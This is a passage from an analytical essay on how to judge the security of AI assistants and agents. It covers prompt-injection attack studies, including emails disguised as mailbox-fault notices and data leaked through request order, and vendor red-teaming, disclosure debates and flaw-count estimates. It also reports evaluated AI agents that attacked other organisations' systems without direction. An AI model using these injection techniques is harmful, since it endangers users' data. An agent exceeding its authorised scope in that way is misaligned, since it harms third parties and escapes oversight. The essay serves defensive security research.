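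A listener that looks for marked strings would catch a plain leak. It would miss ShadowLeak, which encoded the stolen details, and ZombieAgent, which spelled them out through the order of its requests. In a more general test, the tool gives the victim's account one of two secrets at random, changes nothing else, runs the attack, and guesses from the outgoing requests which secret it was. Without a leak, it would guess right in 15 or more of 20 runs only about 2% of the time. This test works for any encoding, as long as the tool watches the right place. In the Hugging Face leak, the information appeared in public download counts, so a listener on the attacker's server would have recorded nothing.

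Some attacks also depend on the order of conversations. ZombieAgent planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory and used it in a later conversation. A tool that starts every test afresh would miss this. The number of sequences to test also grows quickly with their length. With ten possible actions, there are 10,000 sequences of four.

A vendor's tool has its clearest advantage over an outsider's in the feedback it gets. When a planted email has no effect, the vendor can check its logs to find out why, whereas an outsider has to run more experiments. The made-up chain discussed earlier shows how much work this can save.

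The oracle, the part that decides whether a test has exposed a flaw, is probably the hardest to build. A grader that checked whether the model had obeyed a planted instruction would have passed Claude Code in Johann Rehberger's August 2026 test, because Claude never obeyed one. A rule against running a stranger's code outside an isolated environment would have caught the attack, but someone has to think of that rule. Rules about data are harder to write. Sending a contract to a supplier may be what the user wants or it may be a leak, and the tool can't distinguish the two without information about what the user authorised.

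Scanners are already good at repeating saved attacks after a patch, but they lack a way to invent a variant that bypasses the patch. Radware invented such a variant against ChatGPT.

### An automated attack on 63 email applications

One academic team built a tool that meets several of these requirements, and it broke into every application they tried. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, tested applications that let a language model search, write, send and delete a user's email. (The current version of the paper includes tests of models released in 2026.)

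The tool used two email accounts, an attacker's and a victim's. The application under test managed the victim's mailbox, which held invented billing statements and contacts. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the hostile emails, and a script sent them from the attacker's account. After a delay, five minutes by default, another script logged in to the mailboxes to see what had changed. A theft counted only if a particular private email arrived in the attacker's inbox, and a deletion only if the target email was gone from the victim's. For most kinds of attack, the tool therefore did not rely on the application's own report to decide whether the attack had worked.

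Wu and colleagues came up with the idea for the attack themselves. Their emails imitated a technical notice about a mailbox fault and presented the action the attacker wanted as the repair. An ordinary planted instruction competes with the user's request and the developer's rules, but a model that treats this notice as genuine will handle the harmful action as something it has to do before it can finish the user's task.

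They first tried this on agents built with four common programming frameworks and six models, and it worked in 353 of 480 trials (74%). Four stock templates from earlier research, such as one telling the model to ignore its context, worked in only 5 to 8% of trials. A scanner limited to such templates would have reported that these agents resisted more than 90% of attacks.

The comparison with TAP is more useful for judging what people contributed. TAP is an automated method that writes many versions of an attack, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. Its success rate was 33%, less than half that of the method built on the researchers' idea. Neither method got feedback from the agents it was scored on, and TAP might have done better with it. In another test, when Wu and colleagues removed only the false notice from the email, their method's success rate fell to 23%.

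For the real-world test, Wu and colleagues searched GitHub and Hugging Face, reviewed the code and documentation of 104 candidates by hand, and kept the 63 applications that worked with a test mailbox. The tool tried each one with six models on Gmail, then with one model on up to ten email services, and eventually stole the test email in every combination. They count 870 combinations, but 63 seem to appear in both sets of tests, which would leave 807. Both totals cover the same 63 products, and the same basic attack worked on all of them.

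On average, the first success took 1.84 attempts in one set of tests and 1.89 in the other. Just over half of all attempts therefore succeeded, compared with 77% for the same kind of theft in the controlled trials. The real applications were thus somewhat harder to attack.

Wu and colleagues contacted 67 vendors, including the makers of the four frameworks. All four framework makers and 18 of the 63 application vendors acknowledged the risk, and the reports led to 16 CVEs. Wu and colleagues withheld the products' names and the CVE numbers because the flaws were still unfixed at publication. This one university-led project found more vulnerable AI products than the 23 disclosures from Willison's list combined.

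This is good evidence against the view that only manual work succeeds. Once people had the idea, a tool could apply it to dozens of products and prove the harm each time. But the tool never had to search for a way to get the data out, which took much of the effort in EchoLeak. Sending email was one of the applications' normal functions, and 57 of the 63 could act without asking the user. It is unclear how the theft succeeded in the other six, which require a person to confirm sensitive actions. The data also didn't have to get past a link filter or browser policy. The applications came from public code sites, so the result may not apply to a heavily defended product like Microsoft 365 Copilot.

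### OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas

OpenAI has used a tool to devise the attack as well. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack the agent in Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. The company trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by repeating actions that earned a reward.

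Before committing to an attack, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond to the planted text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning. When Radware developed ShadowLeak, it was helped by the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, but it had only those parts.

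In OpenAI's example, a planted email tells the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. Later, the user asks for an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while doing that task and resigns on her behalf.

OpenAI says the attacking model discovered a new class of attacks, which prompted a security update in December 2025. It says the model also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. If so, people don't always have to come up with the idea for an attack. But OpenAI gives no success rate and no count of the attacks, and readers can't check that the strategies were new. The account is still unusual, because most flaws that vendors find in their own products are never made public.

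The attacks in OpenAI's post could unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps, but a long task is different from an exploit chain. An agent that has accepted a false instruction may need many clicks to carry it out, even if no other defence blocks it. In EchoLeak, deceiving the model achieved little until the researchers also found gaps in the link filter and the browser's policy. OpenAI's post doesn't show its attacker getting past separate defences like these. The attacker could probably be trained to do so if the simulator included them and the reward depended on data reaching an outside server.

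### How far AI systems have come as finders

AI systems have advanced much further at finding flaws in ordinary software. In their November 2026 preprint, Lbath and colleagues, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, rated these systems by how much of the work is left to a person, using a scale borrowed from driving automation. The dates below cover flaw-finding in real software since 2024 by AI systems at any organisation, including systems the public couldn't use.

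| Level | What the system can do | First shown |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | – |
| A1 | Advise a person who performs every action | – |
| A2 | Carry out steps that a person specifies | January 2024 |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, with help on setting up targets or when stuck | October 2024 |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without help | June 2025 |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work across many of them for long periods | July 2026 |

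A system reaches a level only if most of its results turn out to be correct. A person may check the results afterwards without lowering the level.

The June 2025 date for A4 is based on XBOW, an automated agent whose maker submitted its findings to HackerOne. The companies that received the reports judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. Without XBOW, the date would be August 2025. By May 2026, independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners. Some of those flaws were in code that experts had examined for years.

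The first case at A5 was an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked other organisations' systems without human direction, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws over days to weeks. Hugging Face, one of the victims, confirmed this. Lbath and colleagues cite similar events since then with models from other companies, including Anthropic and Meta. Models can evidently chain steps, so a tool for testing AI products probably lacks a suitable environment and a way to tell when it has found a flaw more than it lacks persistence.

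Small firms may not have to wait long for comparable models. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the security test scores of closed ones after about eight months. They cite estimates of four to seven months from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI.

The CVE Program also published more vulnerability records, with 89,749 from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records, about one in 40, name an AI system as finder, so this count doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. That share is a minimum because most records don't mention any tool. The true share could be much larger, but the records don't contain enough information to tell how much.

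The number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while the number from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues think code owners have gained the most so far. But the number of different people and organisations credited rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and first-time finders received 70% of the credits. AI tools may therefore be adding outside finders as well as helping vendors, although only 43% of the 2026 records credit anyone.

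These figures provide little evidence about chains in AI products. The preprint covers source code, compiled programs, firmware, smart contracts and web services, and has no category for prompt injection. As described earlier, only about one in 70 vulnerability records for AI components involved an attack that needed a language model, and hosted assistants rarely get CVEs.

Ordinary code also suits automated tools better. An input that exploits a memory error may crash the program every time, which the tool can detect immediately. The tool can often read the source code and run thousands of copies of the program on one machine. An assistant that leaks a document doesn't crash and may still answer the user's question well, and it may not leak the document on the next attempt.

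### AI agents and the ordinary code in AI products

AI products contain a lot of ordinary code, and AI agents have found flaws there. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security firm Codewall, describes an attack on Lilli, an internal assistant that more than 70% of McKinsey's staff use. Codewall gave its agent McKinsey's domain name and no password. Codewall says that within two hours the agent could read and change the entire production database.

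The weakness was SQL injection, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. Lilli's developers had used parameterised queries, the standard fix, for the values in each request. But the software copied the field names straight into the database command, so an attacker could put database instructions in a name. Conventional scanners had missed this. The agent, which couldn't see the database directly, needed 15 attempts and learned more from each one.

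This is Codewall's account of its own agent. If it is accurate, the case shows how an AI agent can outperform a conventional scanner when each attempt returns some information. People still chose the target, so it would count as A4 rather than A5. The attack did not require deceiving Lilli's model, so an accounting system with the same fault would have been just as exposed.

Human researchers have used AI tools to look for flaws in coding agents. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports on a hacking contest in May 2026 in which contestants broke into Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In the debriefings that the article's author attended, every contestant had used a language model at some point. Many had used coding agents to look for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false leads at that stage. Trend Micro considers speed more valuable than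 accuracy here, since searching by hand also produces many dead ends.

The winning flaws in all three products had similar causes. The agents rely on common developer tools with powerful features that are dangerous when an agent uses them, and they ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. Several teams found the same flaws. Two of the four teams that attacked Claude Code had bugs that duplicated others from the contest.

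People still seem to contribute most by choosing where to look. PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, summarises work by the firm elttam, which found six ways to run code in Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. The elttam researchers got little from asking models to find subtle bugs on their own. The models were much more useful for exploring variants after a person had noticed something promising. In the email study, too, people had the idea and a model wrote the versions.

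James Kettle, a web security researcher, observed that giving a model more context can make it less creative, because it becomes anchored to known techniques. An automated tester that starts from a library of old attacks on AI products may have the same problem.

The developers of open-kritt, an AI tool for finding flaws, measure how often a method finds a known bug over many attempts, instead of reporting a single success. An AI vendor could test its own product the same way by restoring the version that an outsider broke, keeping descriptions of the attack out of the tool's reach, and counting how many runs find the same attack chain. The model inside the tool might have learned the chain from published accounts, so flaws that the vendor fixed without publishing would make a better test.

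### What invalid reports cost

A tool that reports flaws also has to be right often enough for someone to read the reports. According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received in 2025 were confirmed. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026. The highest confirmed share in their range was 97%, for wolfSSL, a maker of encryption software.

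Assuming each report takes an hour to check, reviewers spend about 20 hours for every flaw they confirm when 5% of reports hold up, and just over one hour when 97% do. A report on an AI product may take longer because the reviewer has to rebuild the accounts and the mailbox, then run an unreliable attack many times.

The quality of reports has improved. By October 2026, the curl maintainer who had complained about invalid reports was describing a high volume of good ones. That volume creates a different problem, because someone has to fix the flaws. By early November 2026, outside maintainers had fixed the flaws in 5% of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent them directly, and in 25% of another 1,871 that a security firm reviewed first. Google's Big Sleep system sent only 87 carefully selected reports, and the flaws in 94% of them were fixed.

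The programmes differ in their targets and how old the reports are, so the method of reporting may explain only part of the gap. Bulk reports also had low repair rates before language models. Still, Lbath and colleagues advise people who use AI tools to send only flaws they have confirmed, each with a proposed fix, and to publish how many targets and reports a result is based on. They suggest that bounty programmes spend more on review and patches than on further findings. Two programmes now require proof with each report, but nobody has measured the effect.

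Some people propose filtering the reports with AI too. ROI AI (2026) called such filtering trivial and extremely effective in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message sent from a company's sales address to an open-source security mailing list. Jacob Bachmeyer, another list member, objected that a filter could discard a genuine report and leave the flaw unfixed. He also asked how a model could recognise fabrications in a report it had written itself. The evidence described earlier favours Bachmeyer, since GPT-5 recognised only 28% of invalid reports in one test, though newer models may do better.

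### Whether to keep AI-found flaws secret

The same mailing list was debating embargoes, periods in which a finder and a software project keep a flaw secret while they fix it. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle later pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS servers who seemed to agree.

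Bachmeyer argued against secrecy because embargoes have drawbacks and can delay a patch. An embargo is worthwhile only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. When a tool found the flaw, someone else may find it by running the same tool. An honest finder would send the project a duplicate report, but an attacker would exploit the flaw while the maintainers were still keeping it secret.

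ROI AI replied that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under time pressure. It saw no harm in working on a fix in public if the sensitive details stayed private, but said it used language models to collect vulnerabilities that careless engineers had described openly. An attacker could do the same, so a maintainer who publishes a flaw early needs to be able to fix it quickly.

The disagreement depends largely on how often two people find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has only about a 1.4% chance of being rediscovered during a 90-day embargo, so secrecy makes sense. If many people now run similar tools over the same code, the rate could be far higher. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks. It was in PHP, a programming language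 used by many websites, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat bugs discovered with a language model as already public.

The argument carries over only partly to hosted AI products. Outsiders can't run a tool over source code they don't have, which makes duplicates less likely. The vendor can also repair its own servers at once, so a short embargo may be enough. But anyone can send an assistant a hostile email, and researchers who know the same patterns try similar attacks. When three people report flaws in a new product within about a week, as happened with Google's Antigravity, the vendor should probably assume attackers have found them too.

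## What outside disclosures show about a product's security

Assurance is justified confidence that a product meets a stated security requirement. For the email assistant in the earlier example, the requirement might be that nobody can obtain the user's documents just by sending her a message. Without a stated requirement, "secure" is too vague to test. Researchers may have attacked a famous product for years, and its vendor may have fixed everything they reported. Whether that record justifies confidence depends on how hard the researchers looked and on what they found but never published.

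### From outside research to confidence

Longpre and colleagues argue that AI developers can't find all the critical flaws in their own systems, particularly once customers use them in settings that nobody considered during development. Outsiders add independence and a wider range of expertise. This is a good argument for encouraging outside research, but a customer who wants confidence in one particular product has to accept four further claims:

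- Skilled outsiders have tried hard to break it.
- If it had a serious flaw, they would probably have found it.
- They would have published the flaw.
- The vendor's repairs worked, and later updates added no new flaws.

The EchoLeak team and Varonis both found exploit chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is good evidence that outside researchers have put effort into finding its flaws. Most AI products have no such public record of outside testing.

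In a study of 4,080 security fixes cited by Lbath and colleagues, about 7% did not completely remove the vulnerability. The rate could be higher for AI products, given narrow repairs like the one Radware bypassed in ChatGPT.

### What one disclosure proves

A disclosure that others can reproduce proves that the flaw existed in the tested version and that the vendor's earlier checks did not prevent its release. The vendor may already have known about the flaw, as Anthropic said it did about the one Ayush Paul reported. A disclosure reveals little about how good the vendor's checks are, because outsiders don't know how many similar flaws those checks caught.

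A single disclosure doesn't show how many flaws remain in a product, since it is consistent with there being few or many. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, a column on measuring security, considers whether vulnerabilities in software are sparse or dense. Fixing one removes a sixth of the total if a product has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand.

Counting disclosures is a poor way to compare products. Suppose two assistants have 40 flaws each. Researchers find 20 in the famous one and two in the obscure one, and the vendors fix all 22. The famous assistant now has 20 flaws left and the obscure one has 38, but a customer who compared the public records would probably choose the obscure one.

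### What silence is worth

Suppose a customer thinks a product has an 80% chance of containing an exploitable chain of flaws, and no outsider has reported one. The more likely outsiders would have been to find such a chain, the more the lack of reports should reassure her.

The odds that a chain exists start at 4 to 1. If outsiders report no chain, those odds are multiplied by the probability that they would have missed one. If outsiders would find a chain 10% of the time, the odds fall to 3.6 to 1, a probability of about 78%. If they would find it 90% of the time, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or about 29%.

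Both results assume that outsiders publish every chain they find and that nobody publishes a false report. The table also shows the results if outsiders publish only half of what they find.

| Chance that outsiders would find a chain | Probability of a chain after silence, if they always publish | If they publish half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 90% | 29% | 69% |
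| 99% | 4% | 67% |

Unpublished findings matter most when researchers are good at finding flaws. If half of the findings stay private, there is still a 67% chance that a product with no public report contains a chain, even when researchers are almost certain to find a chain if there is one. False reports have a smaller effect. If one in ten products without a chain had a false report, the 29% would rise to 31%.

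Nobody has measured how likely outsiders are to find a chain in an AI product, but data on ordinary software offer a rough guide. Schneier reports in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* that 15 to 20% of the vulnerabilities in a dataset that included Chrome and Android were found independently at least twice within a year, much higher than the 5.7% estimate mentioned earlier. If outsiders had a 20% chance of finding a particular chain in a year, a year without a disclosure would lower the probability that the chain exists from 80% to only 76%. The true chance of finding an unknown chain may be lower than 20%, because flaws already found are probably easier to find than average. However, a product with several chains gives researchers more chances to find one.

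A product can also have serious flaws even if none have been disclosed for years. Where the age of the code is known, Lbath and colleagues found that people reported severe bugs at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate between July and October 2026. Much of this increase was part of a general rise in reports, but the bugs had still remained in widely used software for at least a decade until finders had better tools or looked harder. The same paper cites research in which attacks on previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, so attackers may be exploiting a product that has no publicly known flaws.

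Hosted AI products change often, so a lack of reported flaws soon becomes outdated as evidence of security. A year without reports is little evidence that a connector the vendor added last week is secure.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

The overlap between two researchers' reports can help estimate how many flaws both missed, as described earlier for animal populations. Suppose one researcher reports 20 flaws in a product and another reports 15, with five flaws on both lists. The first researcher found five of the second's 15, or a third. If she also found a third of all the flaws in the product, the total is 60. Together the two found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain unfound.

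With so few shared flaws, the result is sensitive to small changes. One fewer shared flaw would raise the estimate of unfound flaws from 30 to 44, and one more would lower it to 21. Chapman's correction, a standard one for small samples, adds one to each of the three counts before the calculation and subtracts one from the result, giving a total of 55 flaws, with 25 unfound. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six estimators in simulations and found Chapman's the most suitable for two people.

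The calculation requires the two researchers to work independently on the same version, and every flaw to be equally easy to find. Security researchers break these conditions in opposite directions:

- If both use the same techniques, they find more of the same flaws. With ten shared flaws instead of five, the estimate falls to 30 in all and five unfound.
- If one specialises in web filters and the other in hostile emails, they find fewer of the same flaws. With two shared flaws, it rises to 150 in all and 117 unfound.

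The method also can't count flaws that neither researcher had any chance of finding. Suppose a product has 40 flaws of familiar kinds and 60 of kinds nobody has thought of. Two researchers each find 20 of the familiar flaws, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimate is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which matches the number of familiar flaws but omits the other 60.

Anyone counting reports also has to decide which ones describe the same flaw. Ozment built a dataset of eight years of vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system and counted clearly dependent discoveries as one event, because one discovery often leads to the next. Under that rule, several of Johann Rehberger's August 2025 reports might count as one discovery.

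### How the estimates performed on real software

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Six to eight software professionals at NASA read each document, which contained between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers then drew smaller groups of readers and defects from these results to see how the estimates changed.

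Capture-recapture estimates of the remaining faults tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four readers. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults when its assumptions fail. This is probably because everyone finds the easy defects, which inflates the overlap between readers' findings. Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

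These were ordinary defects in documents, but Finifter and Wagner counted security vulnerabilities in web applications. Their paper, *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, examined nine versions of the same application, each written by a different professional team. One of them reviewed the source code by hand, and they also ran an automated scanner against the working applications. The manual review found 71 vulnerabilities and the scanner found 39, including 19 found by both.

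By the simple formula, those figures imply about 146 vulnerabilities, 55 of which neither method found. However, 18 of the 19 shared vulnerabilities were in a single application with no protection against cross-site scripting, an attack that runs a stranger's code in a visitor's browser. In the other eight applications, the two methods had only one of 58 vulnerabilities in common, and the formula gives a total of 738. Leaving out one application raises the estimate fivefold, so the estimate is useless for deciding whether the other applications are safe.

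Specialisation helps explain the small overlap. The scanner found none of the application-wide weaknesses, such as insecure password storage. Eight of the 20 vulnerabilities the reviewer missed were in framework code he had not reviewed. Human researchers and endpoint scanners may likewise find mostly different flaws in an AI product.

Another method estimates how many flaws remain from how quickly discoveries decline. If researchers find 20 flaws in six months, the vendor fixes them, and the same effort then finds 15 more, the researchers appear to be finding a quarter of the remaining flaws each time. That implies 80 flaws at the start and 45 now. Geer suggests applying this idea to a product's history of patches. The method requires steady effort and a product that gains no new flaws, and neither condition holds for public disclosures about AI products. Reports could fall simply because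 a prolific researcher took time off.

A newer approach estimates how likely a user is to run into an unknown flaw, rather than how many flaws there are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) divides the number of defects seen only once by the total number of encounters. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, though individual estimates were too low nearly half the time. The method suits ordinary bugs better than security flaws, because attackers don't run into flaws at random and may look for ones that no normal user would ever meet.

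Vendors could make better overlap estimates than outsiders, who see only published reports. Vendors also receive the duplicate reports, which they usually refuse to pay for.

### What vendors' own tests measure

Vendors' internal tests have one clear advantage over public disclosures: they can record failed attacks as well as successful ones. Anthropic publishes such results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The results depend heavily on where the attack takes place and how many attempts the attacker gets.

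For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, down from 7.6% with the older safeguards. A single percentage can hide how much the results depend on the environment and the number of attempts, as the next model's results show. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

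If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The success rate reached only 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The two later percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have covered only 14 scenarios, with the safeguards changing the outcome in three.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate is below about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

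Rehberger's August 2026 attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 shows why that condition matters. It doesn't contradict the browser result, because he attacked a coding agent.

The vendor decides which scenarios to test and which results to publish. It can give up some control over the scenarios by inviting outside testers, and one of Anthropic's system cards lists external red teaming and a live bug bounty among the tests. Readers still depend on the vendor to report what those testers found. When a vendor buys a testing firm, as OpenAI agreed to do with Promptfoo, more of the results may stay inside the company.

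### Contracted tests and SOC 2 reports

In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack a system within an agreed scope and period. The testers have permission, which removes most of the legal risk that outsiders face. They may also get accounts, source code and logs.

The main limit on a paid security test is time. A test often lasts a week or two, whereas the EchoLeak team needed about three months. The buyer can also exclude the parts of the product that matter most. For example, a test that covers an assistant's website but not its email connection could miss a flaw that leaks documents to anyone who sends an email.

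In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, meaning its procedures and safeguards. The report is often mistakenly called a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company's management can choose to add other categories, such as confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

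A SOC 2 auditor might confirm that a vendor reviews staff access, approves software changes and keeps records of incidents. This is useful to customers, and outside researchers can't normally check it. But SOC 2 doesn't require the auditor to attack the assistant, so a vendor could receive a clean report while its product contained a chain of flaws like EchoLeak.

| Source of evidence | Who chooses the scope | Who sees the result | What it covers |
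|---|---|---|---|
| Outside research | The researcher, within the law and the vendor's rules | Everyone, if the researcher publishes | Successful attacks on whatever the researcher could reach |
| Internal testing | The vendor | The vendor, and the public if the vendor publishes | Success rates for selected attacks on a particular version |
| Contracted penetration test | The buyer, in agreement with the testers | The buyer, and any customers it chooses to show | Attacks on named systems during a fixed period |
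| SOC 2 report | The vendor's management, within the accountants' criteria | Customers and likely customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement | The design of controls and, in Type 2, their operation |

A buyer can make a contracted test more informative by measuring the testers as well as the product. Briand and colleagues trace one way of doing this to 1972, when Mills proposed planting known defects in software before testing it. If testers find eight of ten planted flaws, the buyer can estimate that they have roughly an 80% chance of finding a real one. The calculation about silence lacked such an estimate. The estimate will probably be too high, since planted flaws tend to be easier to find than natural ones.

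Geer proposes hiring three or more independent penetration testers to attack the same target, so that the buyer has complete lists to compare. Going by the NASA results, four would be better. They would also need to use different techniques and each test the whole product, or the overlap between their lists would be misleading. Few buyers are likely to pay for the same test four times, but the cost may be reasonable for an agent with access to a whole company's mail.

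### Products that outsiders seldom examine

Many companies now build AI agents for their own staff, to sort invoices, screen job applications or answer questions about internal documents. Outside researchers face the legal risks and missing disclosure policies described earlier, and they also rarely have an account and may not know that the agent exists. If outsiders had a 1% chance of finding a chain in such an agent, a lack of reports would barely change the customer's original 80% estimate.

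Attackers face fewer obstacles than honest researchers. A criminal can hide instructions in an invoice or a job application, send it to a thousand companies and wait to see whether any data arrives at his server. A researcher can't do that, so internal agents may be easy for attackers to reach even though outside research almost never covers them.

The exceptions described earlier all had unusual openings: McKinsey had a database flaw that could be exploited without a password, the retailer in Rein Security's case had a public app, and the email applications that Wu and colleagues tested had published code. Most private agents have none of these.

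A company that builds its agent on a better-known product, such as Claude or Copilot, gets some assurance from the vendor's work. It benefits when the vendor trains the model to resist planted instructions or repairs a shared component. But the company itself chooses the agent's data, tools, permissions and approval rules, and neither the vendor's system card nor a SOC 2 report on the vendor covers those choices.

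The company therefore has to produce most of the evidence itself. It can write down what the agent must never do. Whenever it changes the model or adds a tool, it can use the marked secrets and planted content described in the previous section to test whether the agent breaks those rules. If it hires outside testers, the contract should cover the agent's connections to mail, files and payment systems as well as its chat window.
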